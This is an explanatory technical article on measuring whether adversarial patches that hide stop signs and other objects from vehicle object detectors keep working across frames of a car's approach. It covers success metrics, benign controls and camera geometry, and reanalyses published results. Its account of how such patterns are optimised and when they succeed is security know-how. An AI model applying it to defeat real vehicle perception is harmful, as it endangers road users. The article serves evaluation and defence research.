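# Testing whether adversarial attacks on object detectors persist across video frames and simulated vehicle cameras

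## What an adversarial attack on a detector is, and why a moving camera tests it

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each around an object, with a class label such as "stop sign" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars run detectors on their camera video many times a second to find other vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and signs. An adversarial attack on a detector is a change to the image, or to the scene in front of the camera, computed to make the detector err. A typical example is a printed pattern that, when stuck to a stop sign, causes the detector to return no box for the sign.

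Researchers have known for years how to make such patterns work in a photograph. A car driving towards the sign is a harder test because its camera records the sign dozens of times. The sign appears small and distant at first, then large and off to one side, and the light may change. Knowing what happens to a single frame helps in judging whether a pattern keeps working through these changes.

### From a camera frame to a list of objects

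A detector first produces many more boxes than it finally reports. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors that produce thousands of boxes for one image, many of them almost on top of one another. Each candidate box has corner coordinates, an objectness score (the model's estimate that the box holds an object of any kind) and a probability for each class. The confidence score is the objectness score multiplied by the class probability, so an objectness of 0.8 and a stop-sign probability of 0.9 give 0.72. Zouzou and colleagues warn that this score often overstates or understates the real uncertainty and comes with no statistical guarantee. A score of 0.72 therefore doesn't mean that 72 out of 100 such boxes are right.

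Two filters then shorten the list. One discards every box whose score falls below a fixed detection threshold. The other, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box, deleting every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeating the process with the remaining boxes. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 40 by 40 pixels, one shifted 10 pixels to the right of the other, share 1,200 pixels and together cover 2,000, so their IoU is 0.6. In an example in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), 60 raw face detections pass the threshold and suppression leaves two, each within a couple of pixels of a true face centre. The textbook applies the threshold first, whereas Zouzou and colleagues apply it last. The order does not change the final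 list if both filters use the same score, because only a higher-scoring box can delete a lower-scoring one.

Some current detectors skip the duplicate removal. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents YOLO26 as the latest in a widely deployed family of detectors. The model has two output stages. The default stage returns at most 300 boxes and needs no duplicate removal, because it is trained to match a single prediction to each object. The other stage produces 8,400 candidates, needs duplicate removal, and is usually slightly more accurate. Two laboratories can therefore both test YOLO26 but use different output stages, and a pattern that works against one stage may not work against the other.

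A hiding attack aims to make the detector miss an object that is there. It succeeds in a given frame when every candidate box around the sign scores below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.20, a best score of 0.19 is a miss and 0.21 is a detection, although the pattern has affected the detector nearly equally in both cases. A count of missed frames therefore means little unless the tester also reports the threshold.

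The standard measure of a detector's quality, mean average precision (mAP), doesn't depend on a single confidence threshold. A box counts as correct if its label matches and its IoU with the hand-drawn reference box exceeds a set value. Precision is the share of returned boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Adding boxes in order of decreasing confidence traces a curve of precision against recall. The area under that curve is the average precision for one class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. mAP@50 uses a required IoU of 0.5, while mAP@50:95 averages over requirements from 0.5 to 0.95.

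mAP is useful for comparing detectors on a collection of images, but it describes a drive poorly because it pools all objects and frames into one number and ignores their order. The mAP can be the same whether the detector misses a sign in forty consecutive frames or in forty scattered ones, but the two cases are very different for a car that has to stop.

### What the attacker wants, and how much of the object the pattern covers

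Besides hiding an object, an attacker may want the detector to report an object that does not exist or mislabel a real one. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences in autonomous driving, describes how these attacks can affect driving. If the detector misses a stop sign or a vehicle ahead, the car can run the sign or hit the vehicle. A false obstacle can leave the car stuck and blocking traffic, and a red light misread as green can send it into a junction.

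The attack's goal also determines what a tester has to count. Hiding attacks are hard to count because success means a missed detection, and detectors also miss unaltered signs, especially distant ones.

Attacks also differ in how much of the object they alter. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) sorts them into imperceptible changes, localised patches and changes to the whole object's appearance. Imperceptible changes work well against image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image, but detectors are generally more robust to them. That leaves changes a passer-by could notice, either a patch on part of the object or a camouflage over most of it.

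The difference matters once the camera moves, because a patch on the rear of a parked van drops out of sight as the camera comes round the side, while a camouflage still shows some of its pattern. Work on hiding people from detectors also moved from single patches to repeating textures that have an effect from various viewing angles, according to *PBCAT* (2025). A stop sign has one flat face, so covering more of it enlarges the pattern but doesn't make it visible from other sides.

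An adversarial pattern can hide an object without touching it. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested one patch that overlapped the object and another that suppressed detections from elsewhere in the scene. When they digitally inserted the second patch at different positions, it stopped hiding a tennis racket once it was roughly 400 pixels from the racket's bounding box. In video from a moving camera, that distance changes from frame to frame.

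### Editing the frames, or fixing a pattern in the world

How hard it is to make an attack persist across frames depends on where the attacker intervenes. In *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker has gained access to a fixed roadside camera's video before it reaches the detector. The attack software finds the pedestrians in each frame and covers them with background from an earlier frame. At a threshold of 0.20, YOLO26 missed every pedestrian in 94.48% of the attacked frames at 1280 by 720 pixels, and in 88.96% at 1920 by 1080. With Faster R-CNN, an older detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, the figure was about 71% to 75%.

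These rates come from 191 daytime frames, sampled every two seconds, and exclude frames for which the software had no clean background to copy. They therefore measure how often the edit works where it is possible, and give little information about continuous video. Hasan and colleagues also noticed a few pedestrians whom the detector missed in the original frame but found in the edited one, although the software had not changed that part of the image. They suspect small variations moved the scores across the threshold.

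An attacker with this kind of access makes a new edit for every frame and can fit it to what the camera has just recorded. Someone who sticks a printed pattern to a sign cannot adjust it afterward. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) build their test around this constraint. The patch stays fixed after deployment, while distance, viewing angle and surroundings vary outside the attacker's control. They call the set of viewing conditions under which the patch succeeds its operational envelope. If $\theta$ is one viewing condition and $S(\theta)$ equals 1 when the attack succeeds there, the envelope is the set of all $\theta$ with $S(\theta)=1$, and a success rate from a single photograph tests only one $\theta$.

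Printing also changes the pattern's effect in ways that digital editing does not reproduce well. Schack and colleagues tested the same patches physically and digitally in one indoor scene, against the older detectors YOLOv3 and YOLOv5. Geometric changes had broadly similar effects in both settings, but coloured light did not. The detector's mAP was 0.4 under a real coloured lamp and 0.14 under the closest digital imitation, a discrepancy they put at about 64%. A lower mAP means a stronger attack, so the digital test considerably overstated the patch's strength.

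### Optimising for many views at once

The early methods computed a pattern for one exact image, and the result often stopped working after a slight rotation or a change of light. In 2017 this fed a dispute over whether stop-sign attacks posed any threat to a moving car. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, published at a conference the following year, answered with expectation over transformation. The idea is to optimise the pattern for its average effect over many randomly sampled changes of view and image quality:

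$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^{*}\mid t(x'))\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\,t(x))\big]$$

Here $x$ is the original appearance and $x'$ is the altered one. $T$ is the chosen range of transformations, such as rotations, distances, lighting and camera noise, and $t$ is one sample from it. The first term rewards a high probability for the attacker's chosen label $y^{*}$, averaged over the samples. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises visible difference from the original. In a hiding attack on a detector, a term that rewards low scores for the object replaces the first term.

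Athalye and colleagues showed that this carries over to physical objects. They 3D-printed a turtle with a computed surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. An image classifier labelled it a rifle, their randomly chosen target, in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and recognised a turtle in 2. The attack worked less often on a baseball with "espresso" as its target, which the classifier labelled espresso in 59 photographs, something else wrong in 31 and a baseball in 10. Both tests used a classifier, so they did not involve boxes, overlap or a detection threshold.

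The method still matters a great deal. When Yuan and Zhang optimised patches without it, the patches had almost no effect outside the view they were optimised for. Strong sampling of transformations made patches work across a substantially wider range of views, but even stronger sampling brought no consistent gain. This comparison also tested classification rather than detection.

The method maximises an average, which does not determine when the failures occur. Suppose a car approaches a sign for ten seconds with a camera running at 30 frames a second, and the pattern hides the sign in 80% of the 300 frames. The detector finds the sign in the other 60. Those 60 frames could be scattered singly along the approach, giving the car only brief, isolated detections, or they could form one block at the end, giving it two seconds of continuous detections at close range. The success rate is 80% either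 way, so a test can distinguish these cases only if it keeps the frames in order.

### A missed frame, a lost object, a car that does not stop

A test of persistence therefore has to measure how one fixed pattern affects detection throughout a car's approach. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed printed stop signs at distances from 45 metres down to 4. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers those 41 metres in about three seconds, or some 90 frames at 30 frames a second, and the sign's width in the image grows roughly elevenfold. If the sign stands three metres to the side of the camera's path, the angle between the direction of travel and the line to the sign grows from about 4 to 37 degrees.

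Such a run can result in a missed frame, a lost object or wrong behaviour, and papers do not always distinguish the three. A missed frame means that the detector returned no box for the sign in that image. A lost object means that the car's software no longer holds the sign in its record of the surroundings. A missed frame does not always lead to a lost object, because the tracker links detections across frames and can keep an object in the record when the detector misses it. Wrong behaviour means that the vehicle does something it should not, such as crossing the stop line. Shen and colleagues treat the gap between detector errors and vehicle behaviour as a central problem of the field, since a missed object may be too far away to affect braking, or the tracker may compensate for the missed frames.

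Wang and colleagues tested whether attacks that fool a detector in individual frames also make a simulated car run a stop sign. They took five pairings of a published attack with a detector, recorded how often the detector found the printed sign at each distance, and fed those rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and a speed controller. The strongest attack, against the old detector YOLOv2, had a frame-level success rate of 71.2%. None of the five made the car run the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, because the tracker had always picked up the sign before the car reached its braking distance. But when the researchers redesigned the patterns to account for the whole vehicle, the rate of violations rose by around 70%.

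The 71.2% equals the average miss rate over nine distance ranges, and YOLOv2 did not detect an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres or the attacked one beyond 25 metres. Averaging the published rates for the ordinary sign the same way gives a miss rate of about 66%. The pattern therefore adds about five points, nearly all of them from the last ten metres before the sign.

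## Defining success and the controls that make it meaningful

The published success rate of 71.2% on YOLOv2 includes every missed frame, whether or not the pattern caused the miss. To avoid this, a tester needs to define success before the first run and record how the detector performs on the same drive without the pattern.

### What to settle before the first run

Defining success starts with the attack's goal, because each goal needs its own rule for marking a frame as a success. *DETOUR* (2026), a paper on backdoors planted in a detector during training, gives such rules. An attack meant to cause a wrong label succeeds if at least one box carries the attacker's chosen class. An attack meant to hide a class of objects succeeds only if the detector finds none of them, so hiding one of two stop signs doesn't count. An attack meant to create a false object succeeds if at least one box marks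 an object that isn't there.

The tester also has to define a detection. The usual rule requires the right label and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box, so a detector can fail while still returning a box. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, digitally placed patches on people in photographs and sorted the failures by what the model returned: nothing (an omission), a box around the patch itself (a substitution), or a box somewhere else in the image (a displacement). On street images taken from a moving vehicle, the patch defeated GDINO-Base, a detector that takes its classes from a text prompt, in 40.2% of the images that counted. Omissions made up only 1.4 points of that, so a test that counts only missing boxes would report 1.4% instead of 40.2%. The definition matters less for YOLO26s, the small version of YOLO26, where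 omissions made up 31.0 of 38.7 points. For a stop sign, it seems best to report the kinds of failure separately, since a car may still stop for a box that is too small or slightly out of place.

Published rules differ widely on overlap. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) proposes that a hiding attack fails if any predicted box overlaps the true box at all, because the detector has still found part of the object. For false objects, *DisPatch* (2025) follows the rule of APRICOT, a benchmark of photographed patches, which requires a wrong box with a confidence score over 0.3 and an IoU of 0.1 with the patch. Comparing an APRICOT rate with one measured at an IoU threshold of 0.5 therefore requires rescoring the images.

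A tester should record the exact weights file, the input resolution and the output stage as well as the threshold, because the detector's name is not enough to identify it. Wang and colleagues tested a stop-sign pattern against Faster R-CNN using images that the pattern's inventors had supplied, and the detector missed the sign only in the farthest distance band, between 40 and 45 metres. They suspect that their pre-trained copy of Faster R-CNN differed from the one the inventors had attacked.

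The unit of success can change the result even more. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks* counts whole images instead of objects, because a single undetected pedestrian is enough to worry about. If an image contains five pedestrians and a patch hides each with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, the object-level rate is 20%, but at least one pedestrian disappears in 67% of such images. Requiring a run of consecutive misses can lower the rate instead. If a pattern hides a sign in 90% of frames, independently from frame to frame, it hides the sign for a full second at 30 frames a second in only about 4% of attempts. If the frames in which the sign is detected come in long blocks, the figure could be close to 90%. A run-level rule therefore has to specify the stretch of road and the number of consecutive misses that count as success.

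Finally, a test of persistence has to keep the pattern the same throughout. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for testing adversarial textures in a game engine, reports two studies that differ on this point. The first computed a new texture for each of 100 combinations of object, camera path, weather, detector and optimisation method, and scored it under the same combination, so it measures whether an attacker can find a working pattern for each condition. Only the second tests persistence, because it kept each texture unchanged through 13 conditions.

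### Success rate and attack gain

Let $B$ be a set of frames recorded under similar conditions, such as one distance band, and let $s(x)$ equal 1 if the attack succeeds in frame $x$ and 0 if it fails. The attack success rate and the attack gain are then

$$\mathrm{ASR}(B)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}s(x),\qquad \mathrm{AG}(B)=\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{pattern}}(B)-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{benign}}(B).$$

The second term of the gain applies the same success rule to the benign control, the run with the unaltered object. Yuan and Zhang compute both measures for each condition and use the gain where difficult views can cause failures without any patch, including for hiding attacks. The problem is much smaller for an attack that needs one particular wrong label, since a model seldom produces that label by accident.

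An early experiment shows how badly the raw miss rate can mislead. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, printed 100 cropped stop signs on A4 paper, both clean and with computed perturbations, and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. With their iterative method, an early version of the YOLO detector missed 71% of the perturbed signs at 0.5 metres and 73% at 1.5 metres. But it also missed 35% of the clean prints at 0.5 metres and 72% at 1.5 metres, so the perturbations added 36 percentage points at the shorter distance and only 1 at the longer one. The similar raw rates conceal that distance alone accounted for almost all the misses at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues concluded that such attacks would not disrupt detection from a moving car, which holds for these single-image perturbations but not for later patterns optimised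 over many views.

Phute and colleagues avoid the success rate as their main measure for the same reason. Using it means assuming that the detector would have found the object in every frame without the attack, but in 14 of their 100 combinations the detector did not find the unaltered object at all. They excluded those 14 and counted 40 successes among the remaining 86, or 46.5%. Counting the 14 as successes would have raised the rate to 54%.

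They report mAP@50 for the attacked object instead, where a lower value means a stronger attack. This gives one scale for many objects and weather conditions, but it still needs a benign control. The unaltered car in their tests scored only 0.89 when the camera flew over it, so an attacked score of 0.80 on that path would mean a loss of 0.09 rather than 0.20. Counting successes also again required a cutoff. The 46.5% refers to attacks that pushed mAP@50 below 0.5, while 72.1% of the combinations showed a drop of at least 0.10.

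Average precision also depends on how boxes rank by score, but a car acts only on boxes that score above a threshold. Suppose a pattern lowers every score for a stop sign from 0.90 to 0.15, and no false box scores higher than 0.15. If the evaluation keeps low-scoring boxes, average precision stays at its maximum, even though a car with a threshold of 0.25 misses the sign every time.

### The distance bands behind the 71.2%

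Wang and colleagues included a control in each distance band and ran at least 400 frames per band through YOLOv2. Subtracting their published detection rates from 100% gives the share of frames in which the detector missed each sign. The 71.2% is for RP2, a pattern published in 2018.

| Distance | Ordinary sign missed | RP2 sign missed | Attack gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% | +41.8 |
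| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% | +10.0 |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% | −4.9 |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% | −3.3 |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% | −0.1 |
| 25–45 m (four bands) | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Mean of the nine bands | 66.4% | 71.2% | +4.8 |

The five farthest bands, where the detector never found the ordinary sign, contribute almost 500 of the 641 percentage points that make up the raw average. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the RP2 sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

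Even the 4.8-point gain depends on how the bands are averaged. All nine bands count equally, although the nearest is one metre long and the other eight are five metres each. A car at 30 miles per hour crosses the nearest band in about two frames at 30 frames a second. Weighting each band by its length, which matches the frames a camera would record at constant speed, gives a miss rate of 74.1% with the pattern and 72.9% without it, a gain of 1.2 points.

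The same subtraction changes the order of the five attacks that Wang and colleagues tested. FTE and SIB are two other published stop-sign attacks. The gains below come from unrounded means, with all nine bands weighted equally.

| Attack and detector | Attack success rate | Ordinary sign missed | Attack gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 4.8 |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 44.5% | 8.8 |
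| SIB, YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 44.5% | 8.6 |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 26.0% | 14.9 |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | 5.2 |

RP2 has the highest success rate but the lowest gain, just below the gain of a pattern with a 5.2% success rate. FTE on YOLOv5 ranks fourth by success rate and first by gain.

A faulty reproduction probably doesn't explain RP2's low success rates. When Wang and colleagues repeated the original outdoor test, they measured a 61.0% success rate within 30 feet (about nine metres), close to the 63.5% that RP2's inventors reported. Rates were far lower in their roadside recordings, which keep the sign to the side of the car's path and cover much of the same range.

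### Counting only what the pattern could still break

Subtraction can understate an attack's effect when the detector often misses the ordinary sign. YOLOv2 found that sign in only 33.6% of frames on average, so no pattern could have gained more than 33.6 points against it. RP2 gained 4.8 of those 33.6 points, which means it removed about 14% of the detections. The corresponding figure is 20% for FTE on YOLOv5 and 5% for SIB on Faster R-CNN, so RP2 no longer ranks last.

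Liang and colleagues build this correction into their measure. They first cover part of the person with a plain grey patch, and keep only the images in which the model still finds the person. If $G$ is that set of images, and $f_i$ equals 1 when the adversarial patch makes the model fail on image $i$, the conditional attack success rate is

$$\mathrm{cASR}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}f_i.$$

Suppose the grey patch causes failures in 60 of 100 images, and the adversarial patch causes failures in the same 60 and 30 more. The adversarial patch's raw failure rate is 90%, and subtracting the grey patch's rate leaves 30 percentage points. But the adversarial patch caused failures in 30 of the 40 images where the grey patch did not, or 75%.

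The conditional rate uses a smaller and easier set of images, which differs from model to model. For InternVL3-2B, a model that locates objects in response to a text prompt, only 305 of the 999 street images remained. In a drive, conditioning would discard most of the distant frames, so a tester should publish the size of $G$ for each distance band along with the rate.

The destruction rate, which Lu and colleagues took from earlier work on printed images, starts from attacks that worked digitally and measures how many stop working once printed and photographed. Let $x_k$ be a clean image, $x'_k$ its altered version, $T$ the printing and photographing, and $C$ a function that equals 1 when the model recognises the object. Then

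$$d=\frac{\sum_k C(x_k)\,[1-C(x'_k)]\,C(T(x'_k))}{\sum_k C(x_k)\,[1-C(x'_k)]}.$$

A high destruction rate means that the attack did not survive. The rate does not measure how many attacks worked in the first place, so an attack that fooled the detector in three images out of a thousand can still have a destruction rate of zero. The formula also leaves out photographs of the clean print, so if the camera is too far away for the detector to find any sign, every attack appears to have survived.

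Lu and colleagues seem to have avoided this second fault in practice. Their published failure rates for the iterative method, 32% at 0.5 metres and 86% at 1.5 metres, match 21 of 65 and 24 of 28, where the denominators are the numbers of clean prints that the detector found at each distance. Their other published rates fit the same pattern. The iterative method therefore still worked on 68% of the detectable prints at 0.5 metres and on 14% at 1.5 metres.

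### Scores, and what the threshold does to them

All the rates above turn a score into a yes or a no. The ratio of objectness scores keeps more of the information:

$$r=\frac{\text{mean objectness with the pattern}}{\text{mean objectness without it}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means no effect, and lower ratios mean a stronger effect. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports ratios of 0.197 to 0.343 for a printed patch on a car's roof, seen from above by YOLOv3. For digital tests, it reports the average reduction in objectness, which reached 85.51% for patches placed around the car. Digital tests can compare scores image by image because each image is available with and without the patch. Two physical recordings never contain exactly the same frame, so testers can only compare averages over each recording.

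The ratio cannot show whether the car would have lost the object. A score that falls from 0.90 to 0.30 and one that falls from 0.30 to 0.10 both give a ratio of one third, but at a threshold of 0.25 the detector keeps the first object and loses the second. Averaging across frames can also hide a few very low scores when most scores barely changed.

The following scores are invented. They stand for eight matching frames of an approach, from far to near.

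| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Sign with pattern | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The three thresholds give different results for the same hypothetical run. The conditional rate here uses the ordinary sign, instead of a grey patch, to select frames.

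| Threshold | Attack success rate | Ordinary sign missed | Attack gain (points) | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 25% | 0% | 25 | 25% (2 of 8) |
| 0.50 | 75% | 37.5% | 37.5 | 60% (3 of 5) |
| 0.80 | 100% | 75% | 25 | 100% (2 of 2) |

The success rate quadruples even though the pattern and detector are unchanged and the ratio of the mean scores stays at 0.60. The gain rises, then falls because the detector also misses most of the ordinary signs at 0.80. The conditional rate reaches 100% on only two frames.

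A tester who picks the threshold after seeing the scores can therefore choose the reported result. Liang and colleagues set theirs by convention, at 0.5 for detectors with a fixed list of classes and 0.3 for those that take classes from a text prompt. For a test of a particular car, the obvious choice is the threshold its software uses. Saving the raw scores lets others recompute the result at any other threshold.

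### Controls for the object, the patch and chance

Every test needs the unaltered object as a control, recorded in the same place and light, with the same camera settings and trajectory. The detector must process both recordings the same way. This control alone cannot show why the pattern works, because any sticker would cover part of the object and make it look unusual.

A plain patch of the same size and position measures the effect of covering the sign. Liang and colleagues found that plain patches affect the models with the tightest boxes most, because covering the middle of a person can pull a precise box below the required overlap while a loose box still passes. A benchmark without this control would penalise the more precise models.

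A random texture with the same size and contrast as the adversarial pattern adds similar visual clutter but isn't computed to fool the detector. This control is needed because clutter alone can defeat a detector. In tests by Phute and colleagues, a random texture hid a car completely in some conditions. The contrast should match because a fainter texture would blur into a plain patch at a shorter distance than the adversarial pattern does. It is better to test several random textures in case one is unusually effective. For a physical test, they should be printed with the same printer and paper as the adversarial pattern.

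Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the detector misses the unaltered sign in 20% of frames, the sign with a plain patch in 28%, with a random texture in 45%, and with the adversarial pattern in 60%. The attack gain is 40 points, but the adversarial pattern adds only 15 points over the random texture, so anyone would get most of the effect by using a random texture.

Repeated runs help distinguish real effects from chance. The negative gains between 10 and 20 metres in the RP2 table could equally be noise or the result of the pattern making the sign slightly easier to detect. If each band had 400 independent frames, the standard error of the difference would be about three points, so gains of −4.9 and −3.3 would be weak evidence of a real effect. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so the real uncertainty is larger. Filming the whole approach several times with each sign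 and comparing the runs gives a better estimate than filming more frames of a single approach.

In a simulator, repeating a run with identical settings may only reproduce the same result, so something has to vary between repeats. Wang and colleagues varied the car's starting position and made ten runs for each combination of attack, detector and speed. Ten runs are too few to rule out a rare failure. If a pattern made the car run the sign in 26% of attempts, a set of ten runs would still show no violations about one time in twenty.

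## Choosing the distances and viewing angles to test

An attack's success rate applies only to the views tested, and a car's camera captures only certain views as the car approaches a sign. The car's path determines the sign's apparent size, viewing angle and position in the image, so a tester can work out these views before filming.

### How large the sign appears

A pinhole camera is a simplified model in which all light enters through a single point. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ forms a triangle with that point, and the sign's image forms a smaller triangle of the same shape behind it. If $f$ is the focal length, the distance from the point to the image plane, and $s$ is the sign's width in the image, then

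$$\frac{s}{f}=\frac{L}{D},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{fL}{D}.$$

$D$ is measured along the direction the camera points, and $s$ and $f$ are both in pixels. The focal length in pixels is the focal length in millimetres times the image width in pixels, divided by the sensor width in millimetres. For example, a 6 mm lens on a sensor 7.68 mm wide and 1,280 pixels across has a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

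Suppose a car with this camera approaches a sign that is 0.75 metres wide and centred three metres to the side of the camera's path. The car drives at 25 miles per hour (11.2 metres per second) from 45 metres away to 4 metres away, and the camera records 20 frames a second. The car moves 0.56 metres between frames, and the camera records about 73 frames in 3.7 seconds.

| Distance | Sign width | Angle to the direction of travel | Sign centre to image centre |
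|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 17 px | 3.8° | 67 px |
| 30 m | 25 px | 5.7° | 100 px |
| 20 m | 38 px | 8.5° | 150 px |
| 10 m | 75 px | 16.7° | 300 px |
| 5 m | 150 px | 31.0° | 600 px |
| 4 m | 188 px | 36.9° | 750 px |

The image extends 640 pixels to either side of its centre, so the sign's outer edge leaves the picture at about 5.3 metres. A photograph taken from 4 metres with the camera turned towards the sign shows a view that this car's camera never records.

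Many detectors also shrink the frame before processing it. Reducing the width from 1,280 to 640 pixels leaves the sign only 8 pixels wide at 45 metres. Lu and colleagues cited this resizing when explaining why YOLO struggled with distant signs. A test plan should therefore list the sign's width at the detector's input as well as the distance in metres.

The same formula applies to details of the pattern. A one-centimetre square on the sign is 2.5 pixels wide at 4 metres, one pixel wide at 10 metres and less than a quarter of a pixel wide at 45 metres. As the distance grows, fine detail blurs away long before the sign becomes invisible.

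### When a slanted view narrows the sign

The viewing angle $\beta$ is the angle between the line of sight and a line pointing straight out of the sign's face. Only the part of the sign's width that lies across the line of sight contributes to its width in the image, and that part is $L\cos\beta$. For a camera that always points at the sign, the width in the image is therefore about

$$w=\frac{fL}{D}\cos\beta.$$

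At 60 degrees the sign looks half as wide as it does head-on. This narrowing is called foreshortening.

A camera fixed to a car doesn't turn to follow the sign, so the sign drifts towards the edge of the image, where a flat image plane stretches objects. Let $\alpha$ be the angle between the camera's direction and the line of sight. The straight-line distance to the sign is $D/\cos\alpha$, and a small angle covers $1/\cos^2\alpha$ times as many pixels as it would at the image centre. Together these give

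$$w=\frac{fL}{D}\cdot\frac{\cos\beta}{\cos\alpha}.$$

If the sign squarely faces oncoming traffic on a straight road, $\beta$ equals $\alpha$ at every distance and the cosines cancel. The sign in the example therefore has its full width of 188 pixels at 4 metres (on a sensor wide enough to show it), even though the line of sight is 37 degrees off the direction of the road. A sign turned 20 degrees away from the road appears 92% as wide as a square-facing sign at 45 metres, but only 68% as wide at 4 metres.

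Rotating a sign in front of a camera is a poor imitation of driving past it. Rotating the sign by 37 degrees shrinks its width in the image to 80%, but a forward-facing camera doesn't record this narrowing when the sign faces the traffic. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier stop-sign tests for moving the camera straight at the sign and rotating the sign to vary the angle, because cars pass signs at the roadside.

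### Why most frames show a small sign

Let the car start at distance $D_0$ and drive at constant speed $v$, with a camera that records $\eta$ frames a second. After $F$ frames it has covered $vF/\eta$ metres, so $D=D_0-vF/\eta$. Substituting $D=fL/s$ and solving for $F$ gives the number of frames recorded by the time the sign reaches width $s$, and the derivative gives the number of frames per pixel of width:

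$$F(s)=\frac{\eta}{v}\left(D_0-\frac{fL}{s}\right),\qquad \frac{dF}{ds}=\frac{\eta fL}{v\,s^2}.$$

When an object's width in the image doubles, the number of frames per pixel of width falls to a quarter. Speed and frame rate change the total number of frames but not their distribution over image sizes. Wang and colleagues derived this relation and found a similar distribution in 30 simulated approaches at 25 miles per hour. An earlier attack, FTE, sampled sizes evenly instead.

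In the worked example, the sign is narrower than 50 pixels in 73% of frames and wider than 100 pixels in only 9%. If a tester spread the sizes evenly between 17 and 188 pixels, those shares would be 20% and 51%. The test would then overstate the success rate on the road of a pattern that works only when the sign is wider than 100 pixels (51% instead of 9%) and understate that of a pattern that works only below 50 pixels (20% instead of 73%).

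The formula assumes constant speed. A car that brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared, one of the rates Wang and colleagues use, must start braking about 22 metres from the sign to stop 4 metres before it. It takes twice as long to cover the braking distance as a car that keeps a constant speed, so it records about 66 frames instead of 33. When the detector controls the brakes, the benign control can therefore contain far more close-up frames than the attacked run. Comparing the two runs within distance bands prevents this difference from distorting the attack gain.

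### The 2017 dispute over distance

Lu and colleagues made distance central to the debate by arguing that a car would detect an altered sign in most frames because it sees the sign from many distances. Besides the destruction rate, they calculated a relative detection rate, which is the share of altered prints that YOLO found divided by the share of clean prints it found. A rate of 100% would mean the attack had no effect. Under their iterative attack, the rate rose from 45% at 0.5 metres to 96% at 1.5 metres.

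In one of Lu and colleagues' own tests, however, the attack worked better from farther away. When they used a one-step method to compute perturbations against a traffic-sign classifier and showed the prints to YOLO, the relative detection rate fell from 70% at 0.5 metres to 23% at 1.5 metres. They suggest that the attack's coarser pattern was easier to recognise at a distance. The sample was only 30 clean prints and 30 altered ones, and the published rates at 1.5 metres correspond to YOLO detecting 9 clean prints and 2 altered ones. Still, the result shows that a pattern may work best at a distance other than the closest one tested.

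The experiment also provides little evidence about most of a car's approach to a sign. YOLO missed most of the clean prints at the longer distance, 1.5 metres. At that distance, a print that fills the 21-centimetre width of an A4 sheet looks as large as a 0.75-metre sign does at 5.4 metres. The shorter distance corresponds to 1.8 metres. These equivalent distances are much shorter than the 20 to 45 metres from which a car captures most of its frames of a sign.

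Lu and colleagues also tested from a moving car. They attached printed signs to a real stop sign, mounted a camera on the windscreen and ran the detector at two frames a second over several approaches. The altered signs rarely caused errors. On one approach the detector labelled the sign a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest. They attributed the mislabelling to low resolution and ordinary detector error. They give no detection rates for these drives. At 25 miles per hour, two frames a second would mean one frame every 5.6 metres, so the test could easily have missed a short stretch of road where a pattern worked.

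They added that a simple majority vote over recent frames would correct the remaining errors. But a vote can help only where the detector usually finds the ordinary sign, and at 1.5 metres it did not.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) tested the RP2 attack on a classifier, using video filmed from a moving vehicle. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign produced the attackers' chosen label in 84.8% of the frames. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) points out that the researchers first cropped each frame to the sign, whereas a detector has to find the sign itself. Lu's group then tested these signs on YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and neither detector was fooled (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017).

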